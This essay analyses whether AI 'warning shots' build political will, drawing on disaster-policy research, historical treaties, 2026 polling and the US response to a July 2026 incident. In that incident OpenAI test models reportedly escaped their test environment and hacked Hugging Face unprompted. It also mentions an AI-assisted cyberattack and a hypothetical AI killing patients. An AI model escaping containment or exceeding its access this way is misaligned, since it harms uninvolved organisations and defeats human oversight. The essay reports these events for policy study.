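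But people who accept that AI was responsible may still want more of it. After the 2025 operation, Anthropic argued that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. If a hostile state were behind the attack, people would probably direct their anger at that state. Repeated failures of AI-assisted defence might eventually turn people against AI, though by then they might also have grown used to the attacks. A warning shot might therefore fail to create political will because people never learn that AI was involved, as with a horrifying pandemic, or because hardly anyone is surprised, as with a cyberattack that plainly involved AI.

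### Habituation, misplaced blame and acceleration

The cognitive scientist Rachit Dubey has found in large experiments that people reset their idea of what is normal every few years, so a big change made in small steps causes little alarm. Showing people whether a lake froze each winter produced a stronger sense of urgency than showing them a temperature curve. AI progress looks much more like the curve, because companies release slightly stronger models every few weeks. Armed robots have also advanced gradually. Police drones dropped tear gas in 2018 and again in 2024, and each time there was regional outrage but no lasting response. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines.

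The essayist Gwern Branwen, whom a reader quotes in reply to Elmore, writes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so people can disagree about whether the event was a narrow escape or proof that the danger was exaggerated. Many people treated Bing Chat's threats as a joke because it obviously could not carry them out. Early signs of a dangerous ability will often look just as incompetent, because a system that could use that ability well would cause actual harm instead of a near miss.

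People can also blame the wrong cause. Elmore imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this would minimize costs and suffering. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital would report a power cut, and another, citing someone in its IT department, would report a bad software update. A family might suspect murder. By the time an investigation found the common cause, much of the public would have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and the industry would have good reason to encourage doubt. The scenario is rather pessimistic, since thousands of similar deaths would attract many investigators. Still, Birkland's research also suggests that a confusing event has less effect than a clear one.

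Even an accurate account of the cause can be too narrow. Blaming one company for releasing a faulty model leads to a fine or a recall. People demand new institutions when they conclude that nobody can yet test these models properly. The forum post *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* raises the further concern that different political groups now get such different news that they may never agree on what happened.

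The worst response to a warning shot may be to speed up the technology, as the United States did with rocketry after Sputnik. Military demonstrations are especially likely to prompt this response. If software written by an AI let one drone defeat ten others, generals would probably want to buy it. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30 per cent, and a public that sees machines destroyed in place of soldiers is unlikely to want fewer machines. Dependence on AI has a similar but milder effect. If hospitals or banks cannot run without a system that has just misbehaved, switching it off may look more dangerous than patching it.

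### Whether a warning shot is necessary

Some people who share these fears about AI think governments could act without a disaster. They point out that concern has been growing anyway, and very quickly since the start of 2026. Job losses could turn people against AI even if no system ever escaped control. On this view, most people care about the danger once they notice and understand it, so less harmful incidents or deliberate public statements might be enough.

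Their most distinctive argument is that a single AI incident could kill everyone, including political leaders. In most of the disasters that people compare with AI, politicians could wait because their own lives were never at stake. If leaders understood this difference, they would treat the risk of such an incident like a possible war with a rival power. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union at least claimed to want complete disarmament.

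The nuclear case supports only part of this. Governments did take an untested weapon seriously, despite doubters such as Admiral Leahy. But their first response was to build it, and the fear of annihilation brought only limited disarmament during the Cold War. Fear for one's own survival can motivate action, but that action can just as easily be an attempt to get ahead of the enemy.

American politics in 2026 shows a similar division. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump resisted, arguing that China would gain an advantage. A defender of the theory can reply that Trump does not yet believe that AI threatens him personally. If so, the theory depends on something convincing him,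 and a warning shot is one of the obvious candidates.

The evidence on public statements is also discouraging. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) looks at the best-known warnings, including the 2023 statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, and finds little strong evidence that they raised public interest in regulating AI, although they got a great deal of press coverage.

Some readers of the no-disaster argument object that it relies too heavily on logic. They say people hold many beliefs emotionally and change them when something vivid happens to them, less often because of history, and hardly ever because of an abstract forecast. One of them adds that a film, a detailed fictional scenario or a video game might also be vivid enough to change minds.

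### Do incidents change opinion?

Polls from 2026 allow a rough test, because that July an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If people change their minds mainly after vivid events, opinion should have moved after the hack and not much before it.

Public opinion had already shifted a good deal before the incident. YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race rose during 2025, with no disaster to explain it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), dated 13 July, before the intrusion became public, found 89 per cent support for independent review of the most powerful systems and 80 per cent support for federal power to block a risky one. Support was already so high that an incident could have raised it only a little. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)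 found 86 per cent in favour of independent safety standards, even at the cost of slower development. The two polls asked different questions, so the drop from 89 to 86 is not meaningful, but there is no sign of a jump.

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, while 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Only a third worried more about AI agents acting on their own than about people misusing AI, even though the summer's most prominent incident involved AI acting on its own. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also published in September, suggests that opinion did shift. None of these polls followed the same people from before the incident to after it, so they cannot separate its effect from that of everything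 else that happened that summer.

Worry about AI has grown much more in some groups than in others. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups lived through the same events, so vivid events and persuasive arguments cannot explain the difference on their own.

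A warning shot may need to change voters' priorities more than their beliefs. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken shortly before the July intrusion. It found that 27 per cent thought human extinction from AI likely, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Politicians have little reason to spend effort on something that voters approve of but do not prioritise. A warning shot could matter a great deal if it changed that ranking, so a later survey should check how many voters put AI in their top two.

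Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced the congressional agenda when people discussed the economy, but not when they discussed ethics. This supports the prediction that job losses could produce political will, although a law written to protect jobs might do little about a dangerous model.

Experts may respond to different evidence. In one study, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked what would change their minds. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1 per cent. They said they would raise it to 0.25 per cent if a series of AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, and to 1 per cent if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The evaluators' finding would therefore change their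 estimate more than the incidents would, though neither would change it much, and people are not always good at predicting their own reactions.

Campaigners are already using the July intrusion in their messaging. The consultancy Engagious had focus groups react to messages about AI. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with familiar harms such as lost jobs, then describing the intrusion, and only then turning to future catastrophe. The firm reports that this approach works with men and women on both the left and the right. Focus groups are too small to show how the public reacted, but the advice to begin with jobs is consistent with Schiff's finding.

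### Hoping for a warning shot and preparing for one

Some advocates of AI regulation openly hope for a warning shot. Elmore calls this callous and says it distracts campaigners from their job of preventing disasters. If her hospital story is at all realistic, deaths from a warning shot would probably achieve nothing.

If a type of AI is going to misbehave, it is better that it does so while it is weak and people can still correct it. This is a reason to prefer a small disaster to a large one, but not to prefer a small disaster to none. One reader suggests that campaigners hope for "windows of opportunity" instead of warning shots. Such a window can open without anybody being hurt, as happened with ChatGPT. Another reader values accidents because engineers learn from them in detail, as air-crash investigators do, even when no politician needs persuading. That is a good reason to investigate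 every accident thoroughly, though not a reason to want one.

Wanting a warning shot can also damage judgement. Researchers who believe the danger is extreme have a motive to exaggerate ambiguous results, and if they do it often, people may ignore a result that shows real danger. Anyone who caused an incident on purpose would be doing the harm themselves, and the people who plan for warning shots explicitly reject this.

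A warning shot can create political will only if people notice it. That requires tests for dangerous abilities and process regulation of the kind Casper and colleagues describe, because the companies best placed to detect a warning shot are also those that publicity would hurt most. To make people less likely to tune out alarming findings, the public institutes that test AI could combine them in one prominent report every six months instead of publishing a steady trickle of papers. Because this would delay urgent findings, it is better suited to reporting trends than emergencies.

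Some planners think the first two or three days of news coverage largely fix how people understand an event, so they want to decide beforehand who will brief ministers, who will speak to journalists and which policy they will ask for. But the first explanation of an AI accident will often be wrong. If campaigners blame AI within hours and the cause turns out to be a power cut, they will find it harder to persuade anyone next time. People can safely prepare general background and the policies themselves.

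Preparing policies in advance supplies Kingdon's second stream and lets critics find the faults in a bill while nobody is frightened. Planners also propose asking sceptical officials beforehand what evidence would convince them that action was needed, and getting them to agree to that standard, ideally with a commitment to act if it is met. This directly addresses Branwen's complaint, because officials would find it harder to dismiss an event they had already said would convince them. Officials can still break their word, and the event they named may never happen.

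## What past disasters and near-disasters produced

Governments agreed on two binding treaties within five months of the Chernobyl accident, and people who hope that an AI accident would lead to international rules often cite this response. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, which had the same official severity rating, governments agreed only on a voluntary plan. Other disasters led to a treaty years later, or to an arms race.

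### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted a reactor core at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but officials contradicted one another and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and its cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier.

The American regulator tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. That December the industry founded and paid for its own watchdog, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO set standards, inspected plants and compared their results so that weaker operators felt pressure from the others. Operators had a selfish reason to accept this, since another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

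No treaty followed. No other country had suffered harm, and the United States could correct the faults by itself. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began voluntary safety reviews of plants in 1982, and by early 1985 it had published guidelines on how states could warn and help one another after an accident.

Those guidelines were ready when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected the radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after pressure from Sweden. Fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany, but no rule had obliged the Soviet Union to tell its neighbours. In September, states adopted one convention on early notification and another on assistance. They acted much faster because the IAEA already had staff, the Soviet Union was already a member, and the Soviet government had a new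 policy of openness.

These conventions cover what states do after an accident, and neither made any reactor safer. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on nuclear safety until 1994, and even that relies mainly on members reviewing one another's reports. Plant operators acted sooner, and in 1989 they set up a world association modelled on INPO. What governments agreed within five months was therefore the easier part of the problem. An AI treaty on the same model might require governments to report a dangerous incident without limiting what anyone could build.

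The IAEA was more experienced by March 2011, when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. By September its members had endorsed an action plan, but it was not binding. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the 1994 convention that would have put pressure on states to upgrade old reactors. Members could not agree on it, and in 2015 they settled for a non-binding declaration.

Most of Fukushima's contamination stayed in Japan or went out to sea, so other countries suffered less than they had from Chernobyl. Governments had also filled the most obvious legal gap in 1986, and the remaining proposals would have been more burdensome for them. Two accidents are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

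### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Chemical companies lobbied against regulation for a decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production of CFCs. Countries have since phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

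Much of what a treaty needed was already in place when the ozone hole became public. The UN Environment Programme had spent years organizing talks. Two months earlier, governments had signed a framework convention that committed them to cooperate but set no limits, and they had agreed to aim for a protocol with limits in 1987. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support regulation because it had substitutes that it expected to sell at a profit. The Reagan administration generally disliked regulation, but Secretary of State George Shultz accepted the science and argued for a strong treaty.

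The protocol began with partial cuts that members could tighten later. It also restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, which gave them a reason to join.

It is harder to say how much the ozone hole contributed to the Montreal Protocol. The hole made the danger vivid, but negotiators had chosen their target year before they heard about it, and they finished on schedule. When the protocol was signed, scientists had not settled what caused the hole, and researchers were still flying aircraft into it that month to take the crucial measurements. The treaty was not simply a response to a warning shot, though the hole probably made it stronger or easier to pass.

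### COVID-19

COVID-19 killed far more people than any of these accidents, and it followed smaller outbreaks that served as warnings. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments revised the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, they adopted no new binding agreement, despite many calls for better coordination.

In December 2021, almost two years into COVID-19, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty. On 20 May 2025 they adopted what WHO calls the world's first Pandemic Agreement, though it gives WHO no direct enforcement power. The agreement is still not in force because the members left the hardest question for a later annex.

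The annex concerns what countries owe one another when they share a dangerous pathogen. NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes the dispute. Wealthy countries want scientists to have quick and easy access to genetic data. They point out that Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, which helped others develop vaccines rapidly. Poorer countries remember that wealthy countries then bought enough doses to cover their populations several times over. They want users of the data to first sign contracts guaranteeing poorer countries a share of the resulting vaccines and drugs.

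Wealthy countries have agreed that 20 per cent of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to WHO, but they oppose requiring a contract to see the data. One compromise would leave the data open and require a contract only when a company wants to sell a product. Critics reply that the company could refuse to sign by then. The United States has left WHO and is making its own deals with individual countries, which could weaken the system.

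An eighth round of talks in September 2026 achieved little. Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits in the next round, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027, more than seven years after the pandemic began.

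Domestic legislation came much faster, but it mostly dealt with the emergency. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) counted 11 laws on COVID-19 that the US Congress passed between March and August 2020, including an $8.3 billion health package and a $2 trillion relief package. The laws paid for testing, care and economic support, or made existing programmes more flexible. None changed policies or institutions to prevent another pandemic. The study covers only the first months, when relief was bound to come first, but governments' later neglect of preparation suggests that timing was not the only reason.

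### Shocks between rival powers

The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons could do. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, from mining uranium to making bomb material. The authority would have had the power to inspect, and no state could have used a veto to escape punishment. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working.

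The Soviet Union also said it wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but it wanted states to ban and destroy them before setting up controls. The American plan would have required the Soviets to open their country to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the Americans to disarm before they could check whether anyone else was building one. In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet support the plan was never carried out.

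People disagree about how sincere either government was, but even sincere governments would have struggled to agree on the order of the steps. More fear would not have solved that problem, because each side's fear was partly of the other.

The Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik on 4 October 1957 worried the US public, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit might also deliver a nuclear warhead. An American admiral dismissed Sputnik as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but within a year Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into teaching. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was three times its pre-Sputnik level.

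A plan already existed before Sputnik, too. In 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush proposed a foundation for basic research with an initial budget of $33.5 million. Congress eventually created it but gave it only $3.5 million in its first full year. Sputnik led Congress to provide the money. Americans saw the danger as falling behind, and the available plans were for catching up, so Sputnik did not lead to restraint. This case is a reason to doubt that a warning shot from a Chinese AI system would slow down American developers.

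The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to some restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in June 1963 and agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests that summer. They had been discussing a test ban since 1958, but the final talks took less than two weeks. The talks succeeded partly because the ban left out underground tests, which would have been the hardest to verify. These first agreements helped lead to larger ones, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first limits on strategic missiles in 1972. Both leaders had seen the same danger in the crisis, and they could accept the first agreements without relying on each other's honesty.

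### Treaties that came before a disaster

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, although no catastrophe had happened in Antarctica. The treaty bans military activity and nuclear explosions on the continent, sets aside the members' competing territorial claims and lets them inspect one another's stations. Scientists from the twelve countries had recently worked together there during the International Geophysical Year, and the treaty let that work continue.

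The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts in June 1966, and the treaty opened for signature the following January.

States can therefore agree on a treaty without a disaster. But these agreements required their members to give up fairly little. Neither superpower had much use for a base in Antarctica, and ground-based missiles were better than satellites for delivering warheads. An agreement to limit advanced AI would ask states and companies to give up something they are already spending heavily to get. The two treaties are a reason to negotiate before a technology becomes valuable. That time has passed for much of AI, but it may not have passed for uses that nobody has yet developed or come to depend on.

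### Five proposed conditions

People who have studied these cases for lessons about AI have proposed five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a warning shot:

- Existing institutions: a body with experts and diplomatic standing can bring states together and draft a text.
- Clear attribution: people can establish what caused the harm.
- Cross-border harm: several countries suffer damage directly.
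- Political alignment: the states that matter have compatible interests.
- Available solutions: a technical or legal remedy already exists.

The table applies them to the cases above. Some of the ratings are debatable.

| Case | Institution | Attribution | Cross-border harm | Alignment | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic control, 1946 | New | Yes | Feared | No | Drafted | None |
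| Antarctica, 1959 | Partly | No event | None | Yes | Yes | Binding treaty |
| Cuban crisis, 1962 | Partly | Yes | Feared | Partly | Yes | Hotline and partial test ban within a year |
| Outer space, 1967 | Yes | No event | None | Yes | Yes | Binding treaty |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | Little need | Yes | No treaty; new industry body within nine months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
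| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding limits in 28 months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | Voluntary plan in six months |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Treaty text in just over five years, annex unfinished |

Institutions were clearly not enough. WHO was over 70 years old when COVID-19 appeared, and the IAEA had more experience when Fukushima happened than when Chernobyl did. Institutions seem to speed up agreement once governments want it. Chatham House, a London think tank, similarly found in its own case studies that crises more often put existing mechanisms to work than lead to new ones. INPO is a partial exception because the industry created it from nothing in nine months, but it needed no agreement between states.

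Attribution and cross-border harm were not necessary either, because states adopted the Antarctic and space treaties when no harm had occurred. Both may matter more when a disaster is supposed to motivate states to act. Chatham House argues that the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 fed political division and damaged the basis for a better response next time. The pandemic annex, however, is held up by disagreement over who should get the vaccines, which could continue even if governments agreed on where the virus came from.

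Political alignment fits the results best. Every binding treaty in the table came when the main states had compatible interests, at least on the narrow point they settled. But this explanation is partly circular, because the main evidence that the states were aligned is that they agreed. To predict an outcome, someone would have to measure alignment before the negotiations, for example by asking what each state would lose under a particular draft. By that test, the 1946 plan looked doubtful from the start, while the ozone talks looked much more promising once DuPont expected to make money from substitutes.

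The table has only nine cases, but its five conditions could combine in 32 ways even if each were simply present or absent, so many other explanations would fit equally well. The safest lesson is that preparing an institution and a draft in advance saves time once governments decide to act. AI currently has no institution that combines technical expertise with the ability to bring rivals together, as the IAEA does. Alignment among governments is harder to produce, though a draft can help if it requires little at first or, like the Montreal Protocol, makes staying out costly.

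### What larger samples show

Writers choose cases like these because they are famous and well documented, and an accident that led to a treaty is more likely to be both than one that changed nothing. A list of famous cases therefore makes disasters seem to lead to change more often than they do. Political scientists have avoided this problem for several kinds of disaster by choosing the events before looking at what followed.

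Birkland calls the events he studies "potential focusing events" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will get. He defines such an event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, it affects a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. After earthquakes, an organized group of scientists and engineers could explain what had gone wrong and propose changes. Congress learned less from hurricanes, which had no comparable group.

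The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 is one of the clearest examples of a disaster leading to legislation. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for years, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. School shootings in the United States also attract enormous attention, but they seldom change policy. DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and colleagues explain that opponents mobilize as quickly as supporters. They also cite research suggesting that one event is rarely enough, and that policy is more likely to change as experience accumulates. If the same holds for AI, the first serious incident may change policy less than later ones.

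COVID-19 does not fit Birkland's definition well. It was rare and very harmful, but it developed over weeks and spread everywhere, and health officials knew about it before the public did. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues compared it with earlier outbreaks by counting how often new diseases came up in Congress and in the *New York Times* in each quarter from 1995 to 2020. COVID-19 got far more attention than any of the others. An event can evidently dominate politics without most of the usual features, so the definition may be a better guide to what lawmakers do with their attention than to how much attention they give an event.

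*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested more broadly whether disasters lead countries to improve prevention. It covered 85 countries that had rated their own progress on 22 disaster-prevention goals, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study compared the number and severity of each country's disasters in 2007–2011 with its long-term average, then checked whether its ratings had improved by 2011–2015. Countries that had suffered more than usual did not improve more and, if anything, improved slightly less. The result held for deaths, economic losses and the number of people affected, and for both rich and poor countries.

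Of the 85 countries, 63 reported some improvement, and those that had been through a quieter period improved at least as much as the badly hit ones. Someone who studied only the badly hit countries would probably have found that most had better policies afterwards, and might have credited the disasters. It is easy to make the same mistake with famous accidents, because some of the treaties and safety rules that followed them might have come anyway, as the 1987 target for an ozone protocol suggests.

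The study has limits. Governments rated themselves, and all 85 countries had suffered some disaster, so the study can only compare countries that suffered more with countries that suffered less. The scale also evidently misses some important reforms. Japan reported no change after the 2011 tsunami, although it replaced its nuclear regulator the following year. A weak average also doesn't rule out a strong effect in particular countries. Like Japan, Chile had losses far above its normal level, but it reported the second-largest improvement in the study.

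*Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), from the same research group, works at the smaller scale of cities. It matches 673 disasters with 3,604 protective measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. Cities were more likely to act after recent disasters than after older ones, and deaths had little effect on what they did. Economic losses led cities to take more measures against the same type of disaster, but only in countries with stable politics and a civil service that appoints people on merit. This is some of the best evidence that capacity has to exist before the shock, although wealthy countries have both more property to lose and better governments, and the two effects are hard to separate.

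Cities that suffered frequent disasters took fewer measures against other types of hazard. A city that keeps flooding, for example, builds flood defences but may neglect heatwaves. This gives reason to doubt that a modest AI incident would prompt protection against a much larger and different one. After a cyberattack by an AI system, governments might improve network security and do nothing about models that can evade human control.

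A very severe disaster can also leave too little money and attention for prevention. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, built an economic model in which a disaster makes voters more worried about the future but also destroys output and requires rebuilding. Policy weakens whenever the lost output and rebuilding outweigh the effect of the added worry. In the model, this is a particular risk after the most severe disasters, because as severity increases, rebuilding costs keep growing while the extra worry adds less and less support for prevention.

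Galanis and colleagues illustrate the idea with eight storms that struck Western Europe in 1990. The four countries with the most abnormal year, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, passed fewer laws to cut greenhouse gas emissions over the next decade than 12 of their neighbours, even though concern about global warming had tended to rise more where the damage was greater. The comparison covers only 16 countries, and counting laws gives a carbon tax, which Denmark adopted in 1992, the same weight as a minor measure. Galanis and colleagues treat it as an illustration, not a test. The model still gives a plausible reason why a larger warning shot might not produce a better response.

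*Do natural hazard events and disasters trigger political and legislative change?* (Ricart Casadevall, 2026) reviews research on disasters that affected food and fibre production and finds limited evidence that they led to new legislation. Governments more often reviewed their policies or moved responsibility from one body to another. *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change* (Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti, 2026) examines 428 articles and criticizes the field for explaining outcomes after the fact instead of predicting how a crisis will change policy. Its sample probably exaggerates the link, because the search was for articles that mention a crisis together with policymaking or policy change, and researchers seldom write about crises that led to no change.

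*Change in policy regimes for disaster risk reduction in Fiji and Nepal*, by contrast, finds that large disasters did speed up reform in both countries. Fiji's continuous political leadership let the government build on earlier work, while Nepal acted under international pressure. The historian Jan-Henrik Meyer compares disasters to catalysts that work only in a society already prepared to respond, a view reported in the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *The Political Impact of Environmental Disasters* (2025). That would explain how disasters can have almost no effect on average but a large effect in a few places. It also means that a government planning to wait for a warning shot needs to know whether a disaster would lead to reform in its own country, which it cannot predict from the number of deaths.

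## What governments did after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Around 9 July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing began to escape from their test environment. Between 11 and 13 July, without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July and disclosed its role on 21 July. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien describe it as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organization's systems entirely on their own, and tell policymakers to treat it as a warning shot.

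Some security experts had expected that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would make governments regulate. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether the intrusion was that event. By 6 December, four and a half months later, many proposals and one set of voluntary promises had followed, but very little new law.

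### Proposals in Congress

The first bill appeared on 23 July. It would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). Two days is very little time to draft a bill, so its sponsors probably had much of the text already, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would suggest.

Seven weeks later, on 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) also describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were preparing. The bill would ban superintelligent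 AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. OpenAI replied to the senators that it had investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report.

The most likely route to a law was private talks between Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people who knew about the talks told the news site Semafor that this was the only realistic chance of passing an AI safety law before the November elections, and that a bill might come within a week. Senate negotiators reportedly wanted a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 14 September 2026).

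None of this reached a vote before the elections. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed three bills, from Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley, but gave no timetable for any of them. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to schedule their bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. President Trump still opposed regulation, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September.

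The next day Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". Hawley argued that developers should be strictly liable for what their systems do, while Chris Painter of METR, an organization that tests AI models, asked for more public disclosure of models' abilities and of incidents. Krishnan (2026) covers the hearing in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. A hearing can inform a bill but does not itself create legal duties. As of early December, there was no sign that Congress had passed any of these proposals.

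### The White House Accord

On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

In the one-page Accord, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also agreed to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The second promise is aimed at the kind of failure that had just happened.

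Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of safety failures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it but called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. The Accord mentions possible future laws or regulations but commits nobody to them. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop calling AI "artificial intelligence", the one binding instruction about AI he gave them that day.

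A task force called the Super Intelligence Force is in charge of following up. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. One of its leaders is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and other problems. The task force also asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering biosecurity as well as cyberattacks and control over models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

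The Accord contained no dates. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, when they met the task force:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

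The board meeting is the weakest of the five commitments because the White House says only "will aim to", as quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors' deadline is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only hiring them. As Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and all the pledges remain voluntary.

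The nuclear industry's response to Three Mile Island was also voluntary, but a single body, INPO, inspected every operator's plants. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. An auditor who depends on one client has a reason to be lenient, and the results of six auditors using six methods would be hard to compare. Shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for something closer to INPO, a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

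### Laws that already existed

The European Commission did not need a new law, because the EU's AI Act already required companies that develop the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks from them. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Legislators had set that date two years earlier.

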